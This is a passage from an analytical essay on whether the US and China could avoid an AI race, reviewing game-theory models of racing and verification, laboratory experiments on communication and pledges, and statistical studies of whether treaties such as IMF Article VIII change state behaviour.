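However, a close race isn't always the most dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a wider gap lowers the risk between mild rivals but raises it between bitter ones. In a related model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind and either weak or only moderately hostile does not deploy risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

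The information in Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's models is about who is ahead, and the states have no agreement to keep. Their results suggest that a forum in which two nearly equal governments compared their best unreleased systems could make each more reckless. The models give no such reason to avoid exchanging accident reports or safety methods, which tell neither side much about its chance of winning, and they don't cover evidence that a rival is keeping an agreed limit. Sharing some technology might even persuade a rival to accept limits. *The IAEA Solution*, a model published by the research organisation GovAI, describes a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return. The pact can sometimes enforce itself, because each side does better by keeping it.

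### Whether the prize outweighs the danger

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) are optimistic about cooperation, even though they assume, like Americans who want to race, that superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks) would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. They argue that a rival would then have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. They also argue that a state might not survive losing control of a system able to defeat armies, and that even a controlled system would give a few people enough power to end democracy at home.

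In their model, the United States and China each choose whether to develop superintelligence. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. (Read the usual way, their payoff table swaps the last two figures, but their argument works only if racing alone is worth 2.) This is an assurance game. A state should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, a much lower threshold than the two in three required in the theory section's example.

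Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect. They also think a superintelligence project would be hard to hide because it would need enormous data centres, though they accept that this could change if training became more efficient or were spread across many sites.

The model's weak point is its payoff of 2 for racing alone. If a state thought it could control its superintelligence and use it to dominate the world, it might value that outcome above 10, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman's three dangers are good reasons for a low payoff. But the military advantage that makes those dangers so large would also make success more valuable, and a confident government could weigh the dangers against the gains differently.

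In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) are more pessimistic, mainly about companies. In their model, the cost of getting AI to do a task keeps falling, but the cost of checking its work does not fall nearly as fast because checking takes human time. They argue that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, since the two may share blind spots. In the model, companies eventually gain by deploying systems that nobody has properly checked, while everyone bears the risk. Governments competing for economic or military advantage might face much the same temptation.

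Whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends on how the benefit of racing compares with the risk it adds. Suppose racing brings a state an extra benefit b and adds r to the chance of a disaster in which each of two states would lose L. A state that counts only its own expected loss, rL, races if b is larger than rL, even though it imposes an equal loss on its rival. If both race, each gains b and loses 2rL, so both would be better off holding back if b is less than 2rL. With r = 0.1 and L = 100, a benefit of 15 produces a prisoner's dilemma, while a benefit of 5 gives neither state a reason to race. If racing is worth 5 against a rival that holds back but 15 against one that races, because it then wards off defeat, the result is an assurance game.

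Two governments can both fear AI and still race. For both to hold back, each has to believe that the danger from its own racing is greater than what it would gain by racing while the other holds back. Optimists assume that governments will come to believe this.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how much states would have to fear a catastrophe to pause AI development. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. There is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins, and none if a pausing state wins. Each state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if there is a catastrophe. If W = 1, a state gets nothing from its rival's safe win.

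If two equally capable states with W = 1 and little technological uncertainty both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If one races instead, its chance rises to 82 per cent, and its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). When C is above about 1.6, this is less than the 0.5 it would get by pausing, so neither state wants to break a mutual pause.

A state must fear catastrophe much more to pause alone. Its rival will probably win the race, so a lone pause lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to 12 per cent and gives up most of the state's chance of victory. Pausing alone makes sense only if C is at least 8.9. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in an assurance game, and talks that built confidence could stop the race. If C is below 1.6, they race regardless of any talks.

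Suppose C is 2 and one state is far enough ahead to win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice. The leader would pause whatever its rival did. The laggard would race even if the leader paused, because racing would raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. It would join the pause only if C were about 3.6 or higher. Reassuring the laggard about the leader's intentions would not change its choice, since it already expects the leader to pause.

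A pause is easier when winning brings less of an advantage and when it is less certain that a sprint would succeed. But a state that pauses in this model can still win, and without risk. Pausing here is therefore more like very careful development than a ban, so the model may understate what a state gives up by holding back.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the first AI safety summit in 2023. This evidence shows wider concern, but not that any government puts C above 1.6. Two of the seven authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

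### How growth in computing power wears an agreement down

An agreement that is sound at the start might fail two years later, even if both sides have kept it. Gan (2026) explains in *Agreements Have a Clock* how growing computing power could cause this.

The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. They agree to freeze the capability of their AI systems while safety research continues, and each chooses whether to comply or to advance in secret. If the follower cheats from the start, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. This is twice its original lag because, in Gan's scenario, 81 per cent of the follower's early progress comes from discoveries that spread from the leader, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. If the leader discovers the cheating within those 12 months and can restart at once, it stays ahead.

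But both countries keep installing chips during the freeze. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and research capacity doubles every year. The later a secret project starts, the faster it therefore catches up. After 24 months of perfect compliance, the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up.

Each side's incentive to cheat depends on the payoffs. Gan values a country's survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, and assumes the two sides share control equally unless one breaks out and the other does not respond. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither side advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. The resulting payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, with mutual restraint worth 2.5 after development costs, a successful secret breakout 3.2, an open race 1, and waiting while the rival advances 0.6.

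If monitors have a probability q of discovering a breakout in time, a state that cheats expects a payoff of q + 3.2(1 − q). This is no more than the 2.5 it would get by complying if q is at least 0.32, so cheating is unprofitable even if monitors would miss two breakouts out of three. That may not satisfy a nervous government, because at that threshold a rival that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time.

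As the time available shrinks, monitors have to work harder to keep the same 32 per cent chance of discovery, and their work costs money:

| Months into the freeze | Time the follower needs to catch up (months) | Cost to each side of enough monitoring | What restraint is worth after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

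After month 18.9, the monitored agreement would be worth less than an open race, which is valued at 1, so neither side would willingly pay for the monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would hold until month 31.8, the latest point the model covers for a 36-month freeze. If it cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin. If the follower matched the leader's safety research, the agreement would last until month 25.5, because cooperation would be safer and therefore more valuable.

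If the leader needed two months to restart after discovering a breakout, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. A standing rule that removed this delay by setting procedures in advance would add eight months. Growth in computing power also shortens the agreement. If computing power doubled every three months, the agreement would again last only until month 10.9. Freezing the stock of chips as well as the AI systems would stop the decline, since a later breakout is faster only because the cheat has more computing power.

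Rivals that are more evenly matched have less time to catch each other cheating. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, too little time for an agreement at Gan's baseline monitoring cost. If the two were level, a cheater would take the lead at once, so an agreement could last only if a small lead were not enough to win. If winning took a 12-month lead, the agreement could hold until month 12.4, but if a six-month lead were enough, it could never start. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, equality makes a mutual pause easier because neither side is desperate. Equal rivals might therefore be more willing to agree but less able to check on each other.

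Gan also finds that too much fear of a race can undermine an agreement. In the underlying scenario, a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 2.3 per cent for a 36-month freeze that both sides keep. If governments accepted those figures, a leader that discovered the follower breaking the freeze would keep waiting rather than restart the race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. The threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement is workable from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

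This result depends heavily on Gan's assumption that overtaking the frozen leader is a decisive success. In the same scenario, if the follower cheated from the start while the leader waited out all 36 months, the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This is because the follower's own research is only about an eighth as fast at the same level of capability. If only that final milestone matters, the follower has little reason to cheat.

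States can also protect an agreement by reducing what the first side to break it can gain. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose AI chips with a secure processor that could prove how a chip had been used or enforce agreed rules on its use. They model such agreements with simple payoffs and all-or-nothing choices and outcomes, and conclude that the agreements could be stable under reasonable assumptions.

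With Gan's numbers, if rules built into the chips lowered the value of a successful breakout from 3.2 to 2.8, the necessary chance of discovery would fall from 32 to 17 per cent. At a value of 2.5, it would fall to zero. How far the hardware could lower the value depends on the kind of cheating. Aarne and Petrie expect that a state would have to tamper with many chips to train a forbidden model, but perhaps only one to copy a powerful model out of the protected system.

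### Whether the leader can promise not to use its lead

If a country is openly far ahead, its rivals may fear what it will do with its lead and attack before it is strong enough to act. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask whether the United States could convince its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They call this "restraint", although it would not require the United States to slow down or test more.

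In their account, the United States decides whether to make such a promise and later whether to keep it, while its rivals decide whether to take preventive action. The rivals can rely on the promise only if even an aggressive American government would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Otherwise, such a government would promise peace and break the promise once it was dominant.

Patell and Guest see two obstacles. The first is that a state has more to gain from breaking the promise as it becomes more powerful. If a government would lose 10 in trade and reputation by breaking it, that is enough to deter one that would gain 8, but not one that could gain 100 after a breakthrough in AI. The second obstacle is that governments change. The president who makes the promise may be out of office by the time the state has that power, and officials who meant it may change their minds once dominance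 is within reach.

Public promises are usually credible partly because people would punish a leader for breaking them. Patell and Guest doubt that this would work here. American voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary if the United States benefited. Other governments punish bad faith in later dealings, but a dominant United States might no longer need their goodwill. Patell and Guest therefore also look for steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten rivals. They think credibility might require both a great deal of policy work and technical breakthroughs if everybody is certain that the United States will gain such power.

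The models give more reason for hope when rivals are unsure of the threat they face. Suppose Beijing sees an even chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, an even chance that the United States would get it, and an even chance that it would then threaten China's survival. The combined chance is 12.5 per cent. If talks and new American laws persuaded Beijing to halve only its estimate that the United States would use the advantage this way, the combined chance would fall to about 6 per cent. A government that would risk war at 10 per cent but not at 6 would then decide against it, even if it still did not trust the United States. Lowering that estimate is a more modest and more plausible aim for a forum than creating trust.

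### Payoffs that nobody has measured

The researchers chose the payoffs in all these models. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values for survival and control, and those values determine which game the countries are playing. If control were worth 1.5 instead of 4 in Gan's example, with everything else unchanged, mutual restraint would be worth about 1.4 and a secret breakout 1.2, so neither country would gain by cheating. If the rival advanced anyway, waiting would be worth 0.6 and racing 0.25. Each country would therefore hold back whatever the other did, and monitoring would not be needed for deterrence.

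Negotiators can therefore use a model to work out how much monitoring a given set of payoffs would require, but not to find out which payoffs the US and China have. Asking the two governments wouldn't settle it, because a government that wants concessions has reason to play down its own fear of AI. The payoffs may not even be stable. Roussel and colleagues point out that a country's decisions come from many people with their own interests, and that a party facing an election every four years may put short-term gains ahead of the country's future.

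The models also cannot remove the selection effect. Two governments that valued control at 1.5 might set up the same inspections as two that valued it at 4 and comply equally well, but only the second pair would have needed the inspections to do so.

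## Experiments on communication, pledges and enforcement

Laboratory experimenters know the payoffs because they set how much money players can win or lose. They also remove the selection effect by choosing at random which groups may talk, but the players are mostly students with little money at stake.

### How much talking helps

Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, analysed 35 years of published experiments on the prisoner's dilemma. He found that a model of pure self-interest usually failed to match what people did. The model predicted the opposite effect of monetary stakes from the one observed, and it left out things that influenced players, such as the content of the instructions. The theoretical result that talk cannot make two players cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma applies to players who care only about the payoffs.

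*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 effect sizes and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation (d = 1.01). If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average player who can communicate cooperates more than about 84 per cent of players who cannot. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face talk but only 0.46 for written messages, for which the equivalent figure is about 68 per cent. A channel that carries written notices between two offices is closer to the written condition. The effect was also larger in larger groups, so it may be weaker in a race that is mainly between two states.

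In *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015) examined why people cooperate more after meeting in person. In their experiment, meeting raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. They attributed roughly 74 per cent of this increase to players judging how cooperative the other person was and acting on that judgement. They also tested whether talking makes people feel closer and whether promises bind those who dislike breaking them. If meeting helps mainly because people can judge each other's character, the result may not carry over well to diplomacy. A president may judge a counterpart's character correctly and still be wrong about what the other government will do, particularly after the counterpart has left office.

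Some kinds of communication can reduce cooperation. *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas* describes an experiment in which strangers could make public statements before playing an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some forms of communication did not make efficient play more common, and some made it less common. Players cooperated less when they could publicly commit to an action, which surprised the experimenters.

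### Talk between players who would both rather cooperate

The results are more consistent for assurance games. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, compared messages from one player with messages from both. In a game like the stag hunt, two-way communication always led to the best outcome for both players, while one-way communication did not always do so. This fits the theory, since each player needs reassurance about the other. In another game with a cooperative strategy, one-way messages helped, but two-way messages did not always reduce coordination failures.

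These results bear on Aumann's objection that a hunter would promise to chase the stag whatever she meant to do. Farrell and Rabin suspected that talk would help anyway, and the experiments support them. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reviews earlier work and reports that talk greatly helps players coordinate on the best outcome, even when they can only exchange written messages and a liar would have reason to send the same message. Talk helps less reliably in games where players gain by defecting. In those games it works best face to face in a small group, where people can discuss the problem and get ethically binding promises from each other.

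The experiments are mostly consistent with the theory about where a channel would be useful. They also suggest that messages should go in both directions, which doesn't happen when a government only publishes its own intentions.

### Adding punishment

Political theorists often assume that people cannot make credible promises against strong temptation unless an outsider enforces them. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested this with a common-pool resource, such as a fishery, where whatever one person takes is no longer there for the others. According to the conference version, some groups could talk, either once or repeatedly, others could punish but not talk, and others could do both. States have no outside enforcer either, so these conditions roughly correspond to a hotline, sanctions, and a hotline with sanctions. The published paper, subtitled "Self-Governance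 Is Possible", came out of a research programme on fishers, irrigators and herders who had repeatedly organised their own monitoring and penalties.

However, penalties have to be large enough to work reliably. Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025), in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, review studies in which groups could adopt automatic sanctions. Contributions to the common good rose significantly when the sanction was high enough, in theory, to make free-riding unprofitable. Lower sanctions and disapproval without a fine had mixed results. In an experiment by Masclet and colleagues, disapproval raised contributions only briefly, while the effect of fines lasted.

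### A disaster that begins at an unknown point

Barrett and Dannenberg designed their 2012 experiment to resemble climate negotiations, but didn't tell the players this. They divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into 40 groups of ten. Each player could give up to 20 poker chips to a common fund. Ten of the chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each, and every chip given earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group gave fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. Before contributing, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged an individual amount. Everyone in the group saw these proposals and pledges, which were not binding.

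With the threshold fixed at 150 chips, this is much like an assurance game. If everyone gives 15 chips, each player gets €32.50, including €20 that the experimenters set aside for her at the start. If one player gives nothing while the other nine give 15 each, the group misses the threshold and that player gets €22.75. If nobody gives anything, each gets €16.

In a second version, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, and a computerised wheel picked it after the players had given their chips. This uncertainty turned the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Each chip beyond the hundredth cut the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to each player. With the €0.05 return, giving an expensive chip brought a player €0.20 but cost her €1, so she was better off keeping it, although giving it would have brought the ten players €2 in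 total. If everybody gave all 20 chips, each got €30, but a player who alone held back her ten expensive chips could expect €38.

In two further versions, the loss was uncertain and could be anything from €10 to €20. The threshold was known in one and unknown in the other. Each version had ten groups.

| What was uncertain | Average proposal for the group | Average total of pledges | Average number of chips given | Groups that avoided disaster |
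|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold was known, 98 per cent of players gave at least what they had pledged. Each of the two failures happened because one person gave far less than promised. When the threshold was unknown, players proposed and pledged more but gave about half as much, and at least three-quarters of them broke their pledges. Many used their proposals to encourage others. Some told the experimenters they had proposed less than the ideal 200 because a lower figure would be more believable.

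Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that groups will almost certainly avoid a known threshold if they can communicate and if avoiding it is cheap compared with the disaster. But all 40 groups could communicate, so the experiment does not show how they would have done without it. Evidence on whether communication helps is mixed. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which software made half of each group richer than the rest. Pledges greatly raised these groups' chances of avoiding disaster, because the rich players could signal that they would make up for the poor ones. According to Del Ponte and colleagues, however, pledges made no difference to average contributions when Tavoni's players were equal. Communication may therefore help most when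 the sides have to agree on how to divide the burden, as the United States and China would.

### How much the uncertainty has to shrink

If governments shared accident reports and test results, they might be able to locate the threshold for danger more precisely. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg examined how precise that knowledge would need to be for collective action. They kept the €15 loss and the average threshold of 150 but varied the range of possible thresholds.

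The payoffs imply a dividing line. If the range is w chips wide, one more chip within it cuts the chance of disaster by 1/w, which is worth 15/w euros to the person who gives it. She also gets the usual €0.05. An expensive chip is worth its €1 cost to her if

15/w + 0.05 ≥ 1, so w ≤ 15.8.

If the range is 140 to 160, or 20 chips wide, giving the chip is worth only €0.80 to her, so she should keep it. If the range narrows to 145 to 155, or 10 chips wide, giving it is worth €1.55, so she should give it. Hurlstone and colleagues report that no group avoided disaster when the range was 100, 30 or 20 chips wide, but four groups in ten did when it was 10 chips wide.

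Barrett and Dannenberg's groups played only once, and the range of possible thresholds did not change during play. Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether a warning could help groups that started out uncertain about the threshold. They recruited 240 people at the University of Western Australia, who played in groups of six over ten rounds. Each player started with $40 and could pay $0, $2 or $4 into a common fund in each round. If the fund ended below the threshold, each player lost 90 per cent of her remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, and the others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly learned that the range had narrowed, either to $84–156 or to $108–132.

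The narrower warning significantly increased giving in the second half of the game, compared with no warning. Groups that received it ended with an average of $124 in the fund, compared with $101 for groups without a warning. The wider warning had no significant effect. Seven of the ten groups with the narrower warning reached $120, the middle of the range, compared with three of the ten without a warning, but with so few groups that difference could be due to chance. Only two of the seven reached $132, the amount that made a group completely safe, at $22 a player.

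### Where the likeness to AI ends

The threshold for AI is also uncertain, because nobody knows how capable a system has to be before it can escape control, or how much testing is too little. Two governments could agree that a threshold exists and still each hope that one more training run would not cross it. The experiments suggest that they would then endorse an ambitious common goal and do much less than it required. The experiments also suggest that vague warnings about danger would not change this, and that a forum for sharing safety research would have to locate the threshold quite precisely to alter anyone's incentives.

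Uncertainty about the size of the disaster did not matter in the laboratory, but it may matter for AI. Even the smallest possible loss in the game, €10, was large enough to make a player want her group to reach a known threshold. Some officials may think the loss from advanced AI could be close to zero.

Some other differences may make cooperation easier for states than for the players, and others may make it harder. Ten players shared the benefit of each chip, so its giver received only a tenth of it. With two leading states, each would receive a much larger share of the safety it provided, which should weaken the temptation to free-ride. But a player who kept her chips saved a few euros and gained no power over the others, whereas a state that races might gain a lasting lead. The chips also added up, so a generous player could make up for a mean one. If one careless laboratory can cause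 an AI disaster, another country's caution cannot make up for it. The players also knew the exact odds, which governments do not.

A treaty could set a known limit on something measurable, such as the computing power used in training. But no disaster would begin exactly at that limit, so fear of disaster would not keep states below it. Barrett and Dannenberg reach a similar view about climate change and recommend building the incentive to cooperate into the treaty. They cite the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries outside it. Once a country would lose more from the restrictions than it would gain by free-riding, it wanted to join as long as others did.

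### Pledge and review

The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country set its own climate pledge and provides for others to review its progress. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested whether such a review makes people do more. They chose a game in which, in theory, review should not have this effect.

The players were 195 Magdeburg students in groups of five. Each had five chips that cost €0.10 and fifteen that cost €1, and again each chip given returned €0.05 to every player. If a group gave 50 chips or fewer, disaster was certain and each member lost €20. Each chip beyond 50 cut the chance of disaster by two percentage points, until it reached zero at 100. That reduction was worth €0.40 to each player, so a €1 chip given in this range was worth €0.45 to its giver and €2.25 to the whole group.

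The players proposed group targets, and the middle proposal became the target. They then made pledges, and afterwards gave their chips in two stages. In the groups with a review, the players graded each other from 1 (best) to 6, as German schools do. They gave the grades after the pledges, between the two stages of giving, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's payment.

Average proposals were about 13 chips higher with a review after the pledges or at the end than with no review, and pledges rose as well. Contributions hardly changed when the review came before players contributed or halfway through. With a review at the end, they were 19 per cent higher than without one, which lowered the average chance of disaster from 84 to 62 per cent. This result fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.112). Contributions under that review ranged from 25 to 95 chips, and there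 were only ten groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of this size. It therefore doesn't establish whether review works.

If review at the end helped, it must have been because players anticipated it, since nobody could change her contribution after seeing her grade. Barrett and Dannenberg's regressions suggest a route to cooperation through shared expectations, in which review raised targets, higher targets went with higher pledges, and higher pledges made players expect more of each other. A player who expected one more chip from each of the others gave about 0.77 more herself.

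But one or two free riders were enough to make a group's failure almost certain, because players who had been willing to cooperate gave less once they saw others free riding. Barrett and Dannenberg defined free riders as players who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage. The eleven most successful groups had one free rider in total, while the six that failed completely averaged 1.66 each. Low pledges predicted low contributions, but some people who pledged a lot also gave almost nothing.

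A review might be more useful for getting pledges out of cautious governments. *Making and breaking promises* (Koch and Lange, 2026) studied people who did not know what keeping their promise would cost them. Without a review, this uncertainty led them to make rather conservative pledges, and reviews raised those pledges. A government that promises to delay an AI model is in a similar position, because it cannot know how much it will lose by delaying until it sees what its rivals release.

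### Promises that are easy to keep

Del Ponte and colleagues tested whether fines would make pledges work better. They recruited 371 people from the National University of Singapore's subject pool to play online in groups of three for 18 rounds. Each player chose how much to produce, from 0 to 40 units, and earned more by producing more. The chance that a disaster would wipe out a player's earnings for the round was (the group's total production/100)². In theory, selfish players would produce 25.8 units each, which makes the risk 60 per cent. The best amount for the group was 19.2 units each, with a risk of 33 per cent.

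After three ordinary rounds, some groups could make pledges. Members voted on the pledges, and each then decided whether to join the agreement. In some groups, those who joined paid a fine for every unit they produced above their pledge. The fine was high enough to secure the ideal outcome if everybody joined and pledged enough. In some groups, players also gave each other reputation points, and the winner had a tree planted in her name.

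| | Joined the agreement | Kept their pledge | Pledged to produce less than before | Average production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | – | – | – | 23.5 |
| Pledges | 85% | 90% | 33% | 23.6 |
| Pledges and fines | 80% | 98% | 19% | 24.0 |
| Pledges, fines and reputation points | 67% | 96% | 13% | 23.6 |

None of the arrangements significantly changed production or the risk of disaster. Fines made people keep their promises more often, but most of those promises required no change in behaviour. Anyone who looked only at compliance would have called the agreements with fines the best, which is the mistake the school board member makes in Downs and colleagues' story. Here the experimenters could see what the players would have done without an agreement.

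Strict penalties for breaking an AI safety pledge may be pointless if each government writes its own pledge, and a single rule for everybody might work better. Del Ponte and colleagues cite an experiment by Schmidt and Ockenfels in which groups that negotiated one common commitment contributed more than groups whose members each chose their own. The experiment did not test groups without commitments, and its agreements took effect only if everyone accepted them.

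### From students to governments

Almost all this evidence comes from students. The supplement to Barrett and Dannenberg's 2012 paper lists 20 experiments on uncertain thresholds or losses, and 19 of them used students. Officials have more practice at bargaining and answer to other people for the result, so they might be better both at reaching agreements and at writing pledges that commit them to nothing.

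The stakes in the experiments are also far lower than those governments face. A player in the pledge-and-review experiment could take home at most €38.50 and could not lose her own money. Higher stakes would raise both governments' fear of disaster and their temptation to race, and the experiments do not show which would grow faster. Sally found that stakes do not affect cooperation the way self-interest would predict, which is a reason not to extrapolate from small sums with a simple formula.

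The students also decided alone. Someone who pledges 15 chips and then chooses how many to give may feel bound by her promise. In a government, the diplomat who makes the promise is rarely the official who approves the next training run. Much of the effect of talk in the laboratory seems to come from this personal sense of obligation, so for it to carry over to governments, the official would have to feel bound by the diplomat's promise.

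The experiments probably overstate how well promises would work between states that keep secrets from each other. The software showed every player exactly what the others had given, at no cost and without error, and pledges still failed whenever free-riding was profitable. Two governments that cannot see each other's data centres would have less information. Because every group had perfect monitoring, the experiments don't test whether monitoring helps, but they do suggest that monitoring without a penalty may not be enough.

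Unlike most of these players, governments deal with each other for decades and over many issues. Repetition gives them more ways to punish cheating, but it has not reliably increased cooperation in the laboratory. In ordinary public-goods games, cooperation usually starts fairly high and falls over time. In Hurlstone's groups with an uncertain threshold and no warning, contributions fell over the ten rounds, and in the Singapore experiment production rose slowly under all the rules. None of these players could link the game to trade or security, as states can.

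Experiments set in an AI crisis can come closer to real decisions, but they measure a channel's effect only if some participants have the channel and others do not. If all the officials in a tabletop exercise have a hotline, the organisers can learn who uses it and what goes wrong, but not whether the crisis would have ended differently without it. A survey experiment can measure how inspections affect support for a proposed AI treaty by randomly varying whether the treaty includes them. Public opinion may limit what leaders can promise. Del Ponte and colleagues cite work by Tingley and Tomz, who found that Americans prefer climate pledges that neither overpromise nor underpromise. But survey respondents don't have to give up anything that keeping a treaty might require.

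Researchers can also have language models play the two governments and run the same crisis thousands of times, with and without a communication channel. This avoids the small samples that were a problem in both the review and early-warning experiments. However, a model trained on human writing about diplomacy may reproduce what people say governments do in a crisis rather than what governments actually do, and more runs would not correct that.

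## Statistical studies of whether treaties change behaviour

Governments choose which treaties to join, so any comparison of a treaty's members with non-members is open to the selection effect.

Suppose 100 governments consider a treaty against some trade restriction, and the treaty has no effect. Fifty of them favour free trade and impose the restriction in 20 per cent of years. The other fifty are protectionist and impose it in 80 per cent of years. If 40 of the free-trade governments sign and only 10 of the protectionist ones do, signatories impose the restriction in 32 per cent of years and non-signatories in 68 per cent, so the treaty would appear to cut restrictions by more than half.

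Governments that already support a treaty's aims may be more likely both to sign it and to behave as it requires. If researchers know which governments these are, they can compare those that signed with those that did not, which removes any difference due to prior support. Regression and matching do this for many characteristics at once, but only for recorded ones, and nobody records how badly a finance minister wants reform. Some researchers therefore use a selection model, which predicts which governments will sign and then examines those that defy the prediction. If governments that signed when the model predicted they would not also behave better than their circumstances would suggest, something unrecorded probably explains both. The model estimates the influence of this unrecorded factor and subtracts it from the treaty's apparent effect.

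### The dispute over Article VIII

Political scientists have argued over these methods in studies of Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, which bars members that accept it from restricting payments for current transactions, such as imports and interest. A company that owes a foreign supplier, for example, must be able to get the foreign currency to pay. Members can delay accepting Article VIII indefinitely, but they cannot withdraw once they have accepted it. The IMF rarely punishes violations, so Article VIII comes fairly close to a test of what a promise achieves on its own.

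Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, analysed 133 countries, with an average of about 20 years of data for each. Allowing for economic conditions, she estimated that a country that had not accepted Article VIII had an 87 per cent chance of restricting payments, compared with 69 per cent for an otherwise identical country that had. The effect was largest, at 27 percentage points, about two years after a country had last used restrictions. It had almost disappeared after six years, because by then few countries returned to restrictions, whether or not they had accepted the article.

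Simmons argued that markets enforced the promise. Acceptance gave traders and investors a clear standard for judging a government, and they would lose confidence in one that broke its word. Among countries that had accepted, those with a reputation for the rule of law or with neighbours that complied were more likely to comply themselves. Countries that were borrowing from the IMF complied less, which is hard to explain if the IMF was enforcing the promise.

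Simmons acknowledged in a note that the decision to accept Article VIII depended partly on a country's circumstances, but she did not correct for this in estimating the effect. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) criticised this omission and compared the problem to a drug trial in which patients decide whether to take the drug. The IMF usually encouraged a country to remove its restrictions before urging it to accept Article VIII. Starting about four years before acceptance, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent. In those four years, their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of countries that had already signed.

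Using a selection model, Von Stein found that unrecorded factors that made countries more likely to sign also made them less likely to restrict payments. After she accounted for those factors, Article VIII lowered the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them, and by almost nothing after that. She concluded that the article mostly screens governments. Signing takes political effort, so investors can tell from it which governments are serious about open payments, even if signing doesn't change how those governments behave.

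Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that screening is not evidence against constraint. If breaking a treaty harms a government, governments that expect to break it will not join, so a treaty that constrains its members should also screen them. They added that a government might reform before it signs because it expects to be bound afterwards, in which case some of the improvement before signing is also an effect of the treaty.

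They also found a technical fault. Von Stein's model included a variable marking the years after a country had signed, and this variable by itself reveals that the country has signed. A model of this kind has no valid estimates when one variable gives away the answer. Simmons and Hopkins then reran her model with the correction for unrecorded factors switched off and everything else unchanged:

| Years since the last restriction | Effect without the correction (points) | Effect with the correction (points) |
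|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.7 | 9.8 |
| 1 | 16.4 | 12.9 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

The correction reduces the effect by only about four points in the first two rows, and the effect fades by the third row even without it. Hidden selection therefore cannot be the main reason von Stein's estimates were so much smaller and shorter-lived than Simmons's. Most of the gap came from other choices, particularly how each model accounted for the time since a country last used restrictions. This is a problem for both sides, because two defensible ways of handling time gave quite different estimates from the same data.

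Simmons and Hopkins preferred matching, which compares countries that signed with similar countries that had not. They took 66 countries that they could follow from four years before acceptance to one year after it. They looked for non-signatories that had restricted payments equally often over four years and were similar in other ways, including signs of political will such as openness to foreign capital. Between 42 and 47 of the 66 had a good match. They estimated that acceptance lowered the chance of restrictions by about 18 percentage points in the year of signing and 24 points in the year after, although the second figure could plausibly be anything from 4 to 43.

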